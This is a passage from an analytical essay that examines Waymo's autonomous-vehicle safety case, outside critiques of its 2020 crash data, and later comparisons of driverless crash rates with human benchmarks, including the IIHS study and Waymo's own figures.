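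In their 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues explain how Waymo organises its safety case. For each method, staff must argue that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. They also record the method's limitations and the alternatives they rejected, which makes it harder to present only favourable points. The team that wrote the safety case was independent of the people who developed and ran the methods, but all the reviewers described in the paper were internal. Favarò and colleagues call it "a methods paper, not a results paper", and it contains no target values.

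The 2025 paper is more specific about what Waymo examines before it approves a release. It lists twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What Waymo looks at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether hazards above a risk target have adequate safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
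| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a reference driver such as NIEON |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
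| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, ranked by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve remaining risks within set time limits |
| Field safety | New dangers that emerge during operation |

Several of these criteria include targets or minimum scores, but Favarò, Schnelle and their co-authors deliberately omit the values. One threshold in the high-severity criterion appears only as "X%". None of the three later papers contains a full set of pass marks.

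The targets are undisclosed, but the 2025 paper explains how they are set. The person responsible for each method recommends a target, a committee of senior leaders reviews it, and the Safety Board approves it before the evaluation. This makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result. The Board can also limit a release, for instance by capping the fleet's mileage or introducing the software gradually. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although Favarò and colleagues write that single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

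They argue that industry and regulators must agree on what to measure before they can agree on minimum values. Regulation elsewhere has the same gap. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that European Union rules require manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, and that nobody has specified a reasonable level of risk for automated driving. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that EU and United Nations rules both use human driving as the baseline, but that the UN regulation doesn't tie it to a particular operational design domain. Even without an agreed standard, Waymo could publish the one it uses.

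Waymo (2025) later announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety-case and remote-assistance programmes. The auditors reviewed documents, interviewed staff and spent several days observing the remote-assistance operation. They found that both programmes followed industry guidance and the safety-case programme also met the ISO 15026-2 standard. The audit is better evidence that Waymo follows its own procedures than the company's word. But the announcement gives no pass marks, and an audit of how a company manages its safety case doesn't settle how safe its cars have to be.

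Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes data collected after deployment as the way to confirm that the company's predictions hold in real life. Those data are also the best available test of Waymo's judgement for people who can't see its targets.

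## How outsiders judged the claims, and what later mileage showed

Waymo had driven only 74,000 driverless miles when it published the two papers, too few to check its judgement against results. The first reactions were therefore about how much the company had disclosed and what the 47 contacts implied. Studies of driverless crash rates began to appear in 2023.

### Reactions in 2020

The Verge called the road data "the deepest dive yet" into Waymo's operations and saw both papers as a challenge to competitors. Slashdot excerpted the Verge report at length in *Waymo Pulls Back the Curtain*. Matthew Schwall, Waymo's head of field safety and the lead author of the road-data paper, told reporters that the release was "a major milestone, we think, in transparency". Waymo said no other company had published such a detailed account, including crash data, without a government requiring it.

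VentureBeat was less impressed. It pointed out that Waymo had left out accidents from the early days of Waymo One, as well as its tests in other places, some of which had harsher weather than Phoenix. It also said that nobody had vetted the figures, which gave the company "wiggle room to underreport or misrepresent" its performance. The article ended with a remark about "the black box" from Matthew O'Kelly, who had co-written a report on detecting failures in machine learning, though he was speaking generally and not about Waymo's papers.

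VentureBeat was right that readers had to trust the company's account, though it offered no evidence that Waymo had misreported its data. This matters most for the 29 simulated contacts, because no outsider could rerun the models. Each of the 18 real contacts involved another person who could have contradicted Waymo's account.

Brad Templeton, a Forbes contributor who had taken Waymo's safety-driver training eight years earlier, gave the most enthusiastic verdict. In *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, he estimated that a good human driver would have 40 to 60 events over 6.1 million miles, most of them small dings. Between 22 and 27 would lead to an insurance claim, 12 would be reported to police, and 6 would be injury crashes. He compared these figures with Waymo's 47 contacts, which he thought implied fewer than two modest injuries.

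Waymo's 47 events fall within Templeton's range for a human driver, so calling Waymo "superhuman" depends on his view that none of the contacts was its fault. He also conceded that the Phoenix suburbs are easy to drive in, and that the human rate there might be a half or a third of the rate in tougher places. At that lower rate, a human would have 13 to 30 events, fewer than Waymo had.

His injury estimate is too favourable as well. He gave each of the 17 S1 events a 10% chance of causing an injury, which gives 1.7 expected injuries. But S1 means a chance of at least 10%, so 1.7 is the minimum.

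Templeton's estimate that human drivers would have had 12 police-reported crashes over the same distance is also unfair to Waymo. He based it on the national number of crashes divided by national mileage, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle, and a fleet operator counts every crash that any of its vehicles is in. Waymo later explained the difference using figures for 2022, when the country had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. At the crashed-vehicle rate, the estimate would be about 20.

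A reader of Templeton's website asked how much Waymo and Google stock he held. Templeton answered that the amount was his own business and too small to affect his opinion. He added that he disclosed the holdings because Forbes required disclosure of potential conflicts.

Templeton wanted Waymo to remove all its safety drivers in the area at once. He argued that society should require acceptable risk instead of proof, much as it does when it licenses teenagers after a half-hour test. He calculated that if Waymo eventually provided 10% of American trips, each month of delay would result in 80,000 additional accidents and more than 250 additional deaths.

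This calculation assumes that Waymo's cars were already less likely than human drivers to kill someone, which 6.1 million miles of driving could not show. Templeton answered that a small fleet would reveal a high death rate before it did much harm. That is a good argument for a small launch, which Waymo had already begun, but a weaker one for moving faster.

### Whose fault, and who could have avoided it

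Schwall and colleagues write that "nearly all" the events involved a violation or error by another road user. According to the Daily Herald, Schwall told reporters that all 47 did. Templeton's plausible explanation is that Waymo believed the other party had acted improperly every time, but used the weaker wording because someone might assign Waymo part of the blame in a couple of cases.

Two simulated sideswipes are likely candidates. In both, the Waymo car moved sideways into the path of a vehicle coming from behind. One vehicle was going more than 30 mph over the speed limit, and the other had entered a left-turn lane before it officially began. Templeton considered the other drivers legally at fault but thought Waymo's software should have been better at noticing them.

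An error by one driver doesn't mean that the other made none, a distinction The Verge missed when it reported that nearly all the collisions were "the fault of the other driver". In most cases the police had made no formal finding of fault. Schwall and colleagues themselves warn in a footnote that right-of-way doesn't settle who was responsible, because it doesn't account for violations such as speeding or for whether anyone could have avoided the collision.

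They also warn that human error will make many collisions "simply unavoidable". Yet the operator avoided a collision in 27 of the 47 events. In Event D, a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign, and the operator did better than the simulated software, which braked hard but was still travelling at 31 mph on impact.

Waymo replied that its operators were much better trained than typical drivers. Templeton agreed, and added that the first version of the software didn't need to match them. This is reasonable, since software can drive worse than an alert professional and still drive better than an average driver. But it also means that the other party being at fault is only weak evidence of how well the software avoided crashes.

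Waymo's cars might also have provoked some of the other drivers' errors. Other vehicles rear-ended them 15 times, including once in simulation, and Templeton suspected some of those collisions wouldn't have happened to someone who drove in the usual, more aggressive way. In one, the Waymo car began a left turn and then braked hard, and a driver following too closely ran into it. Templeton also wondered whether the cars' slow right turns had tempted drivers to pass on the right.

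Some commenters quoted in InfoQ's *Waymo Publishes Autonomous Vehicle Safety Report* (2020) thought Waymo's cars got hit because they followed traffic rules more strictly than people do, while another pointed to reports of drivers harassing them. Waymo told Templeton that it had looked for this effect and did not believe it was causing a significant number of accidents.

In *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall examined California's crash reports for automated cars from several companies. In 73% of the crashes in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the car from behind, whereas rear-end collisions make up 33% of all American crashes. A car that rarely hits anything will mostly be in crashes where something hits it, so the rate per mile is more informative than the share. Goodall found no apparent change in that rate since reporting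 began in 2015, even though developers kept improving their software. This may be because the cars' driving style stayed the same or because other drivers remained as careless as before.

### Near misses

In November 2020, Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised how companies filter their disengagements. In *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements*, he imagined a company that reports a disengagement only if a simulation predicts a collision. Leaving out an event is fair if the car would have missed a pedestrian by 10 or 20 feet, but the company could also leave out a miss of one inch, which Koopman thought "ought to count".

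Koopman called this example hypothetical and did not name Waymo or its paper. Still, it describes how Waymo filtered its table, which includes a disengagement only if the replay ends in contact. Schwall and colleagues state that Waymo also examines every disengagement for near misses, so the company could have published a near-miss count. That count would have been especially useful because near misses are more common than contacts.

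Koopman also feared that publishing disengagement rates would pressure safety drivers to wait too long before taking over. This criticism applies less to Waymo's table, because a disengagement that turns out to be harmless in simulation adds nothing to the total.

### The first million driverless miles

*Safety Performance of the Waymo Rider-Only Automated Driving System at One Million Miles* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) covered Waymo's first million miles in Arizona and California with nobody at the wheel. It was a company study, and Schwall was a co-author. The cars had 20 contacts, nine of which caused no damage, and nobody reported an injury. Two of the 20 were serious enough to compare with a national database of police-reported crashes in which a vehicle needed towing.

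The absence of injuries was encouraging but not strong evidence. Templeton estimated that human drivers have about one injury crash per million miles, and at that rate a driver would have more than a one-in-three chance of driving a million miles without an injury crash.

Twenty contacts per million miles is also well above the 2020 figure of about 7.7. The cars had not necessarily become worse, because some of the miles were driven in new places and 40% of the contacts involved parking. Without the parking cases, 12 contacts remain, which is close enough to the earlier rate that chance could explain the difference. Counts that include every touch evidently depend a lot on what the cars are doing.

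*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) was one of the first outside comparisons. Chen and Shladover, who worked at the University of California, Berkeley, with funding from the state's transportation agency, used reports to regulators to calculate crash rates on San Francisco's streets, excluding freeways.

| Type of driving | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
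|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, human drivers | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with safety drivers, several companies | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless test programme | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless paid service | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |

Chen and Shladover considered the driverless samples too small for firm conclusions. Waymo's 14 crashes are compatible with a true rate between about 8 and 24 per million miles, which could be much better or much worse than Uber's. The comparison is also weak because Uber drivers may not have reported every crash, and the driverless cars drove more at night, when there was less traffic.

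Chance is unlikely to explain Cruise's high crash rates, although the company had to report even trivial contacts. The gap between Cruise and Waymo is a reason to judge each driverless car company separately, since Waymo's good results are weak evidence about its competitors.

### The insurers' study

The largest independent study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that period.

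Teoh and colleagues spent most of their effort making the companies' federal crash reports comparable with police reports on human drivers. They started with 1,692 federal records from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They cut these to 736 by dropping those that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or occurred while a person was driving, along with two that had no usable description.

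For each of these crashes, they read the description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored the cost of the car's sensors, because a light bump can destroy expensive equipment that an ordinary car doesn't have. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes, so chance could account for most of the difference.

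The judgement about police reports is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues required at least two of the three of them to agree on each case or settle it in discussion, and they counted every "maybe" against Waymo. The human benchmark is rougher because it covers whole urban areas. Its San Francisco figure includes Oakland, where Waymo wasn't carrying passengers in driverless cars.

Injury crashes were 81% less frequent for Waymo, but part of this reduction came from having fewer people in the cars to hurt, not from driving. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty.

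Teoh and colleagues also judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes. They relied on descriptions that companies had submitted, but the finding supports Waymo's 2020 claim that other people cause most of its collisions. Waymo was, or might have been, mainly responsible for up to ten of the crashes.

Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. If unexpected braking does cause rear-end crashes, the effect is evidently too small to make Waymo's cars more likely than human-driven ones to be hit. They might still be hit more often than automated cars that brake more gently.

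Teoh and colleagues criticized the federal data. Companies often filed several reports on the same crash, blacked out parts of the descriptions and used vague phrases such as "minor damage". No federal rule requires them to report mileage, and only Waymo published enough of it to calculate a crash rate. A 2025 rule change raised the damage threshold for reporting, which will remove many trivial incidents, but the researchers still thought that reading every description by hand could not continue as fleets grew. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion.

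### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers on a public web page. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about a third of them in Phoenix. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show the difference in deaths alone.

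The page partly addresses VentureBeat's 2020 complaint. Waymo takes its crash data from reports it must file by law, and it lists the report numbers so others can repeat the analysis. The mileage figures still come from Waymo, which discloses them voluntarily.

The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference, as the rates of injury crashes per million miles show:

| City | Waymo cars, Teoh and colleagues | Humans, Teoh and colleagues | Waymo cars, Waymo | Humans, Waymo |
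|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 3.25 |

Waymo's rates for its own cars are higher than the institute's because Waymo counts any reported injury, including those too slight for most people to call the police. Waymo also raises the human rate by nearly half to account for unreported injury crashes. In Phoenix, this correction is enough to explain the gap between Waymo's human rate and the institute's.

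In San Francisco, Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is more than five times the institute's. Waymo uses crash data from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. The adjustment is sensible because a taxi in the city centre faces more danger than a car in the suburbs, but the 90% reduction Waymo reports for San Francisco therefore depends heavily on how it models the human rate. In Phoenix, where the two estimates of the human rate are closer, both analyses find a reduction of more than 70%.

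### Why the later record can't prove the 2020 claims

Later data is consistent with some of what Waymo reported in 2020. Its cars had no single-vehicle crashes in the 2020 data, and in the later data they had two that caused an injury, compared with 72 expected for human drivers. Collisions from behind are still Waymo's most common injury crashes.

The airbag figures are harder to reconcile. Waymo's web page and the 2020 paper both count crashes in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle. The later rate for driverless cars in Phoenix is 0.30 per million miles, compared with 1.32 for human drivers. The 2020 paper's eight airbag events, five of them simulated, amount to about 1.3 per million miles, the same as the human rate. The human benchmark covers different years and a wider area than the paper, and eight events are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.6. Even so, the comparison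 doesn't support Templeton's word "superhuman".

The later Phoenix rate is below that whole range, so the difference probably isn't due to chance alone. The software may have improved, or the 2019 simulations may have predicted crashes that wouldn't have happened. The mix of streets was also different. The published data isn't enough to separate these explanations, so the later results can't be used to judge how safe the cars were in 2019.

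Waymo has also replaced the Chrysler minivans, and most of its driverless miles now come from cities other than Phoenix. About 98% of the mileage in the institute's study dates from 2023 and 2024. For 2021, the year closest to the papers, Teoh and colleagues had data on only one police-reportable crash and 328,000 miles in Phoenix, which is almost no evidence either way.

The later record also doesn't show that Templeton was right to want a faster launch. Waymo drove fewer than a million driverless miles in 2021 and 2022 combined, and kept developing its system before its large expansion. Its good results come from that slower approach, so they aren't evidence of what would have happened if it had taken every safety driver out in October 2020.
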